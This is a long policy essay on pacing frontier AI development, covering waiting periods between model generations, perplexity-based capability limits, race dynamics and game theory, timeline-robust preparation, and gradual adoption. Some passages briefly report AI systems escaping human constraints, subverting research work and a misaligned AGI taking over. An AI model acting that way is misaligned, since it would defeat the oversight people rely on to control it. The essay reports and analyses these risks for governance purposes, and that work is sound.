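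The new element is a waiting period: a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Each generation of models speeds up work on its successor, so the wait sets a minimum length for each cycle. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep up in the race. Anthropic has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei calls "very substantial" when US companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

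A simple calculation shows why Amodei also wants strict export controls on AI chips. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the US lead over China at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. If each wait delayed American progress by its full length and Chinese companies did not slow down, two 90-day waits would use up a six-month lead, as would about thirteen 14-day waits. This overstates the lost time, because developers could still use older models during a wait. But a pacing law in one country still depends on that country having a lead, and the size of the lead limits how much the country can slow down without falling behind.

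Critics object to Amodei's position on different grounds. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but points out that Amodei's company was winning it and asks whether the industry should police itself. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) supports much of the proposed law but thinks Anthropic's safety standards are still far too low. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top" in which rivals copy good practice, and admits that this works best if Anthropic is ahead. Mowshowitz thinks this also means racing to superintelligence, which encourages everyone else to do the same.

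### Capability limits and how to measure them

On November 30, the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published OpenAI's essay *People must remain in control of the future*. They want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. Constantin writes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) that they do not say where the first limit should lie, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen to one that didn't. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, called the essay "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in his own *People must remain in control of the future* (2026).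 That is too harsh, because a movable limit can still constrain a company if someone else decides when to move it, though Altman and Brockman haven't proposed who would decide.

They did propose a measure, perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text, with lower values being better. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss is the average of −log(probability) over the tokens that actually follow, and perplexity is e raised to that average. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely options.

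Pachocki had suggested the measure the week before. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects new transformative abilities once models reach a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 (a perplexity of about 2 if the logarithm is natural), but doesn't know what they will be. Companies would stop at an agreed limit until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning.

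Davidmanheim objects that scores from different companies aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two equally good models have a total loss of 100 on the same passage, which one company splits into 125 tokens and the other into 160. Their losses per token would be 0.8 and 0.625, so a limit of 0.7 would stop the second company but not the first. The companies could correct for this by measuring loss per character.

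Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised a more serious problem in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A second stage, reinforcement learning, teaches it skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. Companies could therefore stay within a limit on loss while reinforcement learning made their models more capable and more dangerous. A combined measure might avoid this, and Pachocki did refer to "other measurements", but it would restrain companies only through the parts they couldn't work around.

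None of these proposals depends on a date for AGI.

| Proposal | What its backers would limit | Timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty, November 2025 | Training computation and some research | Superintelligence "hard to predict"; cites expert medians of 2028 to 2033 for automated AI research |
| Employees' letter, July 2026 | Nothing yet; they want the means to do so | None |
| First pacing essay, September 2026 | The rate at which capabilities improve | 6 to 12 months until agents might take over the internet |
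| Second pacing essay, November 2026 | The use of new models to improve later ones | AI may be able to build its successors unaided "in the near future" |
| OpenAI's essay, November 2026 | How far AI may exceed human ability | Thresholds of capability in place of dates |

They forecast, if anything, the arrival of a particular ability, above all the ability to do AI research. This makes the argument easier to check than Glenn's, since an outside evaluator can measure how much AI speeds up a company's work. The Straits Times reports that METR has already done so at Anthropic and found that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. Scher and colleagues wanted the halt to begin before AI could automate AI research, so if Amodei is right about the near future, little time remains for the treaty's stages.

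### The case for staying ahead

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, oppose racing but first set out the case for it. A state races if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before others do. People who recommend racing usually believe that AGI is feasible soon; that a state that controls it while its rivals do not will have a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate the world; that its rivals' security will then depend on which state that is; and that some other state is racing or will do so.

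On these assumptions, a state that slows down is relying on a rival's restraint to keep its independence. Even a small chance that an authoritarian government gains permanent dominance might outweigh the drawbacks of moving quickly. A short timeline strengthens the argument because it leaves less time to recover from falling behind. If AI soon speeds up AI research, a six-month lead could also grow into one that no rival can close.

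Supporters of racing can accept that AGI is dangerous and still argue that safety research depends on progress at the frontier, because researchers need powerful models to study and may need them as assistants. If so, slowing down would also slow safety research. A state also needs a lead if it is to take time for testing without falling behind its rival. AGI could also cure diseases and raise incomes, and each year of delay postpones these benefits.

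Similar views have influenced US policy. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that in 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. In July 2025 the Trump administration wrote in its AI Action Plan that "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". The plan gives no date for AGI. The administration argues that the country with the largest AI industry will set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits. Those advantages would be worth having whether AGI came in 2028 or 2048.

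President Trump has since expressed some support for safety measures. In early November 2026, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). Together, these statements allow safety measures as long as the United States keeps its lead. Amodei also credits the White House with one concrete step, setting up a hotline to China for reporting AI incidents.

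David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, rejected Amodei's November plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). It is reasonable to suspect this of any company that helps write its own rules. Amodei would exempt companies well behind the frontier, so the law would not directly burden small newcomers. But a rule that slows all the leading companies equally helps preserve their ranking, in which Anthropic is near the top.

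#### Rules at home first

A government that wants to stay ahead can still regulate its own companies, and it has good reason to start with them. Axios describes the companies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would slow down if the others did but none wants to do so alone. A state can solve this within its own borders by punishing companies that break the rules, but no authority can do the same to the United States and China. Amodei also notes that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

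Private measures are even quicker. Anthropic could introduce its 14-day wait and admit outside evaluators without anyone else's approval. Amodei claims that such practices spread through recruitment, because rivals notice when candidates say they chose Anthropic for its safety record. He may be right, but he is an interested party, and a company can drop a voluntary practice when it becomes expensive. The evaluators are more promising because they could develop the inspection methods that a later law or treaty would need.

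Domestic rules do not bind foreign developers, so supporters of such rules have to believe either that their country's lead is long enough or that a treaty will follow. Otherwise they face the same six-month problem that Scher and colleagues describe.

#### Deterrence

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a different way to restrain a rival in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state that saw a rival nearing dominance through AI would sabotage its project, first by cyberattack and in the extreme case by bombing data centres. If every major power expects this, none would gain by seeking dominance. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

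Deterrence is attractive because rivals need not trust one another or sign anything, but each needs to know how far the other has got. A state that overestimates its rival's progress may attack unnecessarily, and one that underestimates it may attack too late. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing, though they think carefully designed deterrence might help to avoid a race. A hotline and some agreed inspections would make deterrence safer, but the policy would then begin to resemble a treaty.

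### What China says it wants

China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for AI to remain under human control and opposes exclusive groups of countries that obstruct others' development of AI. In July 2025, three days after the US plan, the Chinese government published an action plan for global AI governance, which treats the UN as the main channel for cooperation and stresses help for developing countries. Neither document gives a date for AGI.

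The tone became more urgent in November 2026, when the essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank, calls this the strongest language on existential risk yet to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. That month, China's economic planning agency also promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering a system's whole life, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026).

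The essay is evidence against the claim that Chinese officials do not take the danger seriously, which would make any agreement pointless if it were true. But an essay in a party journal doesn't bind the government, and a state that is behind has an obvious interest in persuading the leader to slow down. The terms may be a larger obstacle to an agreement. Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States withholds advanced chips, and the 2023 initiative expressly opposes such restrictions. Scher and colleagues offer China terms closer to parity, including a founding seat on the council, and acknowledge that their treaty would give up the US technological lead. Their proposal would therefore be easier for Beijing to accept than Amodei's, but much harder for Washington.

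### A worked example

Suppose two states each choose whether to race or hold back. A state gets a payoff of 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 1 if it holds back alone. Now suppose any race, by one state or both, creates a risk of losing control of AI that lowers each state's payoff by 2.

| Outcome for a state | Payoff without the risk | Payoff with the risk |
|---|---|---|
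| It races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 0 |
| It holds back alone | 1 | −1 |

Without the risk, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by racing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the other holds back, and 2 rather than 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

The risk makes holding back the best reply to restraint. If the other state holds back, a state now gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing. If the other state races, it gets 0 by racing and −1 by holding back. Both holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, because in either case neither state gains by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if each trusts the others to stay at their posts.

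Whether a state should hold back depends on the probability p that its rival will. Holding back has an average payoff of 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1, and racing has an average payoff of 2p, so holding back is better if p is above one half. If the risk reduces the payoff by c instead of 2, the threshold is 1/c. When c is 4, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-four chance that its rival will. If c is 1 or less, no amount of trust makes holding back the better choice.

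The dispute is largely about these quantities. Scher and colleagues think the danger is enormous because nobody knows how to control a superintelligence. Amodei believes developers can make the risks "very small" if they have time to work carefully. Inspection raises p, since a state that can see its rival's data centres has less need to guess. Someone who thinks a cheat could hide a training run will set p low and want to race even at considerable risk.

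The payoff of 1 for holding back alone assumes that a state which falls behind stays behind. If it could catch up later, it might get 2 before the risk is counted, the same as if both had raced. Against a racing rival, it would then get 0 after the risk is counted whether it raced or held back, so it would lose nothing by holding back. The example also assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If a race between two states lowered each one's payoff by more than 1 additional point, a state should hold back even when its rival didn't.

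The date of AGI affects the calculation only indirectly. Inspectors need time to set up their work, so a very short timeline lowers p. But two governments that both expect AGI in 2029 could still choose differently if one trusted its engineers to control AGI and the other trusted its inspectors to check that a rival was complying. The sides seem to differ less over the date than over whether people can control AGI, whether the winner's advantage will last, and whether states can verify each other's restraint.

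### What critics of the race concede

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant the racers' four assumptions for the sake of argument, including that AGI is feasible soon, and still find that racing greatly increases the risks. Their main disagreement with the racers is therefore not about the date. They do note that many people would care less about AGI if it were far off. A short timeline thus gives both sides a reason to have the argument, but it doesn't determine which side someone takes.

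They list five ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe, which they define as at least 100 million deaths or something comparably bad. Misaligned AGI might take over; whoever controls an obedient AGI might use it to dominate the world; a rival might start a preventive war; rapid disruptions might add up to a collapse; or people might gradually hand over power to AI systems that each do as they are told. These risks rest on different assumptions, so solving the problem of misaligned AGI would remove only some of the dangers of a race.

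People who agree that AGI would give its owner a lasting, decisive advantage can still disagree about whether to pursue it, so this belief divides the two sides less reliably than the worked example suggests. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum later question whether AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else. If they are right, there is less to gain from winning the race. But even when they assume AGI would give its owner this power, they see that as a reason not to race. The more a government fears domination by the winner, the more reason it has to attack before the race ends. A malicious winner could also do more damage with that much power.

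They also use a payoff table of their own, which keeps 4, 3 and 2 but gives 0 instead of 1 for holding back alone. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter, and it is unchanged, so the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. But once the cost of 2 is added, the required trust rises from one half to two thirds, because the payoff for holding back alone is lower. People who agree about the risk can therefore reach opposite recommendations if they differ modestly about how bad it is to come second.

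Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against a rival that is certain to race, but they doubt that any rival is, and in 2025 they did not believe that a race to AGI had begun. They add that each state influences the other's choice, whereas the example treats p as a fact about the rival. A government that announces a race gives its rival a reason to join it, while offers of cooperation may bring restraint. The speeches about winning therefore help make p low. Verification can show whether a rival is keeping an agreement, but someone must first persuade the rival to make one.

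The sides also disagree about how people would use the time gained from a delay, which the payoffs leave out. If safety research can advance only by studying stronger models, delay achieves little. Amodei took roughly this view of the pause that campaigners wanted in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Amodei writes that slowing down to study their alignment then would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Amodei now thinks researchers can learn so much from current models that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

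## The case for planning for a range of dates

Some advisers think governments can prepare for AGI without deciding when it will arrive. Bengio co-chairs the World Economic Forum's expert council on AGI with Akiko Murakami, head of Japan's AI safety institute. In May 2026, the council published a briefing paper, *Timelines and Policy Preparedness*. According to the summary in the Forum's *Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence*, uncertainty about the date is delaying action, and the challenge for policymakers is "not prediction, but preparation". The council recommends scenario planning, evidence-based governance, and "no-regrets" actions, which a government would be glad to have taken whatever happened.

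Sarma and colleagues make this case most fully in their RAND study, which language models mostly drafted and the researchers checked. They compare AGI to a war over Taiwan. Defence planners may disagree about how likely such a war is, but they plan their response without waiting for a consensus. Planners can likewise use AGI forecasts to help decide which scenarios to plan for.

About 80 people from government, research and industry discussed such plans at the US Capitol in September 2025. The Federation of American Scientists reports in *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) that some expected AGI within the decade and others in ten to twenty years, while a few thought it too vague or distant to deserve sustained attention. They still broadly agreed that the uncertainty strengthens the case for planning early.

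Greater uncertainty about when AGI will arrive raises the chance of an early arrival mainly for people who expect it late. If someone's best guess is 2045 and the possible error follows a bell curve, the chance of AGI by 2030 is about 0.1% with a standard deviation of 5 years and about 16% with a standard deviation of 15 years. For someone whose best guess is 2028, raising the standard deviation from 2 years to 10 lowers the chance of AGI by 2030 from about 84% to 58%.

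### Too early or too late

The usual argument for preparing now is that being late would do more harm than being early. If very powerful AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards while officials improvise rules. If governments prepare now and it arrives in 2050, they will have trained experts and built testing facilities sooner than they needed to, but will probably have found some use for them in the meantime.

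This asymmetry argument requires only a small probability that AGI will arrive soon. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota write that it would be irresponsible for governments to have no plans even if AGI or superintelligence had only a 5% chance of arriving within five years. Their paper grew out of a workshop that the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, held with Canada's Privy Council Office in March 2025.

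A measure is worth its cost if q × r × H exceeds that cost, where q is the probability that AGI arrives early, H is the harm if nobody has prepared, and r is the share of that harm the measure would prevent. If q is 5%, H is €1 trillion and r is one tenth, a government should be willing to pay up to €5 billion. If H is €100 trillion, the limit rises to €500 billion.

Sarma and colleagues set out this argument but warn against relying on it too heavily. Money spent on speculative dangers can't go to present ones or to useful applications of AI. Badly designed rules favour large companies over start-ups, because large companies can afford lawyers and compliance staff. Such rules may also discourage open-source development and so concentrate power in a few firms. These harms are easy to overlook because nobody can count the inventions that researchers never attempted. Officials can also use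 the argument to defend almost any spending on safety by pointing to a large enough catastrophe.

The argument is weakest on r, which matters as much as q and H. People who use the formula mostly discuss q and H, and for most proposals nobody has estimated r. A treaty that the leading AI powers ignored would have an r close to zero, however severe the harm it was meant to prevent.

### Which measures depend on the date

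Sarma and colleagues look for policies that make sense whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or through some quite different technology, and they call these policies robust. They call a policy timeline-contingent if it makes sense only for some of those dates, and they want officials who adopt one to say which dates they are assuming.

They classify only a few policies themselves. They treat forums for international coordination and expertise in testing AI systems as robust, and strict near-term safety requirements and a wait-and-see approach to jobs as contingent. The same test can be applied to other proposals. The Federation of American Scientists proposed the incident channel and the war games, while Cass-Beggs and da Mota proposed the cyber and biological defences and the permit for AGI. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for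 RAND's European arm, discusses the data centres.

| Measure | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Government experts who can test AI models | Robust | Governments already use and regulate models that they can't assess on their own |
| Secure channel through which companies report AI incidents | Robust | Incidents are happening now |
| War games and contingency plans | Robust | They are cheap, and the gaps they expose would matter in other crises too |
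| Stronger cyber defences and better detection of new pathogens | Robust | Hackers and epidemics do damage without AGI |
| Forums for international coordination | Robust | Present AI systems already cross borders |
| Benefits that workers keep when they change jobs | Robust | They take years to legislate and help in any downturn |
| Strict safety rules for advanced models, imposed at once | Contingent on early AGI | If the danger is decades away, they hold back useful products for little gain |
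| Permits for developing AGI, with worldwide enforcement | Contingent on early AGI | The diplomatic effort is huge and pays off only if someone could soon build AGI |
| Public data centres costing hundreds of billions of euros | Contingent on early AGI | Chips age, and a change in methods could make the investment wasteful |
| Waiting for job losses before adjusting workforce policy | Contingent on late or gradual change | It works only if there is time to react |

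Whether a measure counts as "no-regrets" can depend on its size. A team of twenty people who test models would be worth funding even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. A testing agency with a budget of several billion euros would need a much more specific justification, which would probably include the expectation that AGI will arrive early. The term is a slight exaggeration even for the cheapest measures, because they use staff who could be doing other work.

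### Different signals for security, jobs and research

Sarma and colleagues advise basing security policy on demonstrated capability. To do this, governments need access to new models before release and staff who can judge them. They also need to assess whether a capability makes a difference outside the laboratory. A model may provide a lot of information about pathogens and still be little help to someone who lacks equipment and practical skill. In this area, the researchers advise governments to assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.

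Labour policy could follow measured changes in wages, productivity and jobs. But a government can't set up a retraining system or find money for higher unemployment benefits in the month when it needs them. It has to prepare both beforehand and use the economic data to decide when to expand them. Even this might fail if AI took over a broad range of office work very quickly, because retraining is of little use when there are no comparable jobs to train for.

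According to the same study, support for research and innovation should not depend on either signal. Research programmes, university courses and computing facilities all take years to produce results. A government that cut funding whenever forecasts moved later and restored it when they moved earlier would waste much of the money.

This is a good reason for steady funding, but it doesn't settle what to fund. Sarma and colleagues count American leadership in AI as a benefit in every scenario. Scher and colleagues, who want a treaty that bans some AI research, would consider some of that spending harmful. So the case for a policy can hold across a range of AGI dates and still depend heavily on how dangerous one thinks AGI is.

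### A trigger in practice

A contingent policy needs a signal for when to adopt or drop it. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise the assumptions behind their longer timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of AI research. This is a sensible signal because AI that speeds up AI research could also bring forward other advances.

If the trigger is AI doing half of the research, someone first has to decide how to measure that share. Suppose researchers used to spend 40% of their time writing code, 30% running experiments and 30% deciding what to try next. If AI now does 90% of the coding, 40% of the experimental work and 5% of the deciding, it does 49.5% of the research, just under the trigger. A company that counted only code would report 90%. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking several measures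 at once, including how researchers spend their time, what share of research spending goes to capital, and how often AI systems subvert the work.

#### Who would measure it

The companies are best placed to measure this because they have records of who or what wrote each piece of code and ran each experiment. They also have reasons to keep the results quiet, since rivals could learn from them and regulators might react. Sarma and colleagues therefore suggest that the industry agree on a common format for such records, with government help if necessary. They think outsiders guessing from indirect signs would do much worse.

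Events at Anthropic in 2026 show how hard it is to rely on the company alone. In its public risk report in August, the company estimated that AI had sped up research by less than a factor of two, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In a private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

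An outside evaluator is a better choice, but METR's wider study of Anthropic shows that this approach also has limits. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that the rate of progress had roughly doubled, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. When they included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. They guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

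The public can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it might help competitors. METR also measured the speed of progress, which differs from AI's share of the research. If AI did half the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go twice as fast. But a company could also double its speed by hiring people and buying chips. And AI could do half the tasks with little effect on speed if people had to check everything it did.

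A government could demand the evidence by law if it had staff who understood it. It could also choose a trigger that is easier to see from outside. In July 2026, the World Economic Forum council suggested that new capabilities may show up in cybersecurity before they show up in benchmarks. Victims can detect an attack without a company's permission, though they may not know which model the attacker used.

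#### What would follow

Sarma and colleagues want the trigger to start a review, and advise against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI systems have already passed professional exams and beaten tests that the tests' designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and experts dispute what they mean once AI has crossed them. METR's findings prompted this kind of dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR stresses that much of the withheld evidence has several plausible interpretations.

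The companies haven't settled on a response either. Anthropic publishes figures on its staff's productivity and on how well people can oversee its AI agents, but according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), it has not proposed values at which these figures would trigger limits. On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones. Triggers were supposed to replace forecasts, but a company can still cross its own threshold based on a forecast.

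A review with no consequences is easy to ignore. Governments could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand which questions the review must answer and by when. Crossing the 50% line might, for example, oblige ministers to decide within two months whether to place evaluators inside the leading companies, release money for worker support, or drop programmes that would take ten years to produce results. Similarly, Negele and colleagues raise the possibility that the EU, whose normal procedures often take years, could bring faster ones into force when AI can work on its own for a month, when it disrupts the labour market widely, or when someone credibly demonstrates that it could be used to cause a catastrophe.

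### When preparation comes too late

If the shortest timelines are right, most of these preparations will not be ready. Some heads of AI companies expect human-level AI between 2026 and 2029, and a new benefit system or a generation of trained inspectors could easily take longer. In the formula, r is then close to zero for slow measures, so the product stays small even when the harm is enormous. A reader who believes these forecasts could reasonably conclude that planning for a range of dates prepares for later arrivals but not for the one they expect.

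Sarma and colleagues largely accept this. They write that under the shortest timelines most of the research they recommend "will not matter", because events will overtake it. They argue that governments should therefore start immediately and prioritize what they can do quickly. They add that building forecasting infrastructure that turns out to be unneeded would be a far smaller mistake than neglecting it.

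The advice to start with quick measures is sound. Officials can run a war game, open an incident channel or draft a contingency plan for very early AGI within months. Slower measures should be judged by how much they would help if AGI arrives later, and they can be worthwhile even if they would not help with AGI in 2027. The remark about cost is less satisfying, because it returns to the asymmetry argument that the researchers had warned against relying on. They also return to it when they tell security officials to assume short timelines.

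Negele and colleagues want the president of the European Commission to order an AGI preparedness report, to be delivered within six months. Their model is Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness, though a year after it appeared the EU had fully implemented only 43 of its 383 recommendations. They still prefer a report to immediate action because a mistake could be so expensive and Europe may get only a few attempts. They leave open how to avoid wasting money on premature preparation if AGI does not come quickly, which is one of the questions they want the report to address.

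### A date hidden in the priorities

People who plan for every possible date still have to decide which scenarios to study and what to fund first. Both decisions can reintroduce an assumption about when AGI will arrive.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota combined five paths for AI up to 2030, ranging from a complete stall to superintelligence, with two levels of human control and three possible numbers of leading developers. From the 30 resulting combinations, they chose five scenarios. AI stalls in one and is advanced but short of AGI in another. The other three have superintelligence by 2030, one with several controllable systems, one with a single controllable system, and one with one or more systems that nobody can control.

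They say they preferred extreme scenarios because these are more challenging and more neglected, which is reasonable for a workshop on national security. They also left out the path that ends at AGI because they assumed that superintelligence would follow almost at once, a contested assumption about the speed of progress. Officials who divided their time equally among the five scenarios would spend 60% of it on superintelligence within five years, although the argument for having a plan requires a probability of only 5%. None of the scenarios extends into the 2040s, where the expert survey cited earlier put its median.

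The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* covers a wider range, with five scenarios that run from a new "AI winter", a period of little progress, to an intelligence explosion. This makes it harder to overlook slow progress, but a finance ministry still has to decide how much weight to give each scenario.

The Centre for Future Generations' *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* states a range of 2030 to 2040 "or even earlier", which allows for earlier dates but not later ones. Its executive summary calls this one plausible scenario rather than a precise forecast. The researchers argue that preparing for fast progress builds capacity that stays valuable if progress is slow, whereas preparing for slow progress leaves Europe exposed if it is fast. This holds for expertise and crisis planning, but much less for data centres, which the researchers say could prove wasteful.

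An unstated assumption about when AGI will arrive matters more when a policy costs more relative to its potential benefit. Suppose a €10 million testing unit would prevent €1 billion of damage if AGI arrived early. The unit is worth funding if the chance of early AGI is above 1%, so people with very different timelines can all support it. A €100 billion computing programme that would bring in €200 billion if AGI arrived by 2035, and nothing otherwise, is worth funding only if the chance of AGI by then is above 50%, so the same people will disagree about it.

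The order of spending also depends on which government is preparing. RAND and the Federation of American Scientists write mainly for the US government, and the other two studies are written mainly for Europe and Canada. The studies rank hiring experts who can test the newest models near the top, partly because these governments either host the leading developers or can hope to bargain with them. A government that can do neither and can fund only one new team might do better to hire people who can track how AI affects its exports and jobs. That team would be useful whenever AGI arrives, but hiring it first means accepting a greater risk of being surprised if AGI arrives early.

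## The case that change will be gradual whatever the date of AGI

Planning for a range of dates still treats the arrival of AGI as the event to prepare for. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, a doctoral candidate there, doubt that it will be a major event. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to transform economies over decades, as those did. By "normal" they mean that the lessons of earlier general-purpose technologies apply to AI. They present gradual change as the median outcome but give no probabilities.

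In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they write that AI's effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. If they are right, a finance ministry could misjudge the date of AGI by ten years and lose little.

### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

The 2025 essay separates the invention of AI methods from the making of products, their adoption and their spread through the economy. Narayanan presented a slightly revised version, using software engineering as the example, in a July 2026 keynote to machine-learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026).

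| Stage | In software engineering | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Language models get better at writing code | Computing costs, and researchers who crowd around the same popular ideas |
| Products | Companies turn the models into coding agents | Trial and error is slow where mistakes are costly |
| Early adoption | Programmers move from casual experiments to disciplined use | People have to change their habits and learn the risks |
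| Adaptation | Perhaps each team gets software made for it alone | Firms, training and laws have to change |

The product stage can be slow even when the underlying method is brilliant. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more realistic driving, which produced better data. That loop took more than two decades because developers could not let cars crash as often as AlphaZero lost games. In offices, much of the knowledge people use is unwritten, so developers may have to repeat the loop in each industry and sometimes in each organisation.

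Narayanan thinks adaptation is the slowest stage and has not really started, even in software. He again uses electricity as his example. Factory owners gained little when they first replaced the steam engine with a generator. The gains came when they used electricity's portability to rearrange the whole factory around the production line, which also meant hiring and training workers differently.

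Narayanan says that existing models could already transform the economy if people removed the obstacles to using them. On this view, the delay before economic change has already begun, and much of the change would happen on the same schedule whether AGI came in 2029 or 2039. The argument for gradual change could also be taken to mean that economic change will follow AGI after a fixed delay, in which case the date would still matter.

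### Is AGI a threshold at all?

In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), published in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a company's announcement of AGI will not give anyone a reason to act, because no level of capability has sudden effects. They also think that the usual economic definition of AGI shifts over time. Once AI does a task cheaply, the task loses much of its value and people move on to work that AI can't yet do. "Most economically valuable work" then refers to a different set of tasks, so the threshold for AGI changes even if everyone applies the definition honestly.

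Microsoft and OpenAI, which have a great deal of money at stake, seem to have found the AGI threshold unworkable. Their agreement once let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology by declaring AGI. They have replaced that clause with a fixed date in 2032, according to the blogger natlikethat in *Why there is no AGI*.

A related objection is that AI improves unevenly. GPT-6 Astra's test scores, for example, are too far apart to place on one scale. Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, suggests that people who expect AI to change everything at some point should say which milestone they mean and why. Candidates include fully automated AI research and AI that adapts as well as people do, and a government would prepare for these differently.

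Still, uneven progress doesn't make AGI meaningless. If AI reaches expert level at different tasks in different years, AGI in the strict sense arrives in the last of those years. That target is coherent however far apart the years are, and we can keep it from shifting by fixing the list of tasks, for instance to everything people were paid to do in 2025. The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the dispute depends on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human abilities, and sees no reason why it should stop short.

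The date of AGI is a coherent thing to forecast, but estimates are very sensitive to wording. Sarma and colleagues point out that the survey whose median was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task had a median of 2116 for the full automation of labour. The date is also a poor signal for policy. If AI mastered programming in 2026, legal drafting in 2029 and the management of large projects in 2038, strict AGI would arrive in 2038, years after AI had begun to affect programmers and lawyers.

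### Adoption and jobs in richer economies

Narayanan and Kapoor question whether generative AI has spread unusually fast. About 40% of American adults had taken it up within two years of the first mass-market product, whereas personal computers reached 20% in three years. They argue that PCs were expensive and that the comparison ignores how much people use each technology. If 40% of workers used AI for one hour of a 40-hour week, for example, it would play a part in only 1% of working time.

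These figures describe 2024, when people mostly used chatbots, so they cannot show how fast firms would adopt a system that finishes a week's work unaided. They do show that availability is not the same as use. Anyone forecasting the economic effect of a later system would need to know how many hours of work it does and how much depends on the results, and a count of users measures neither.

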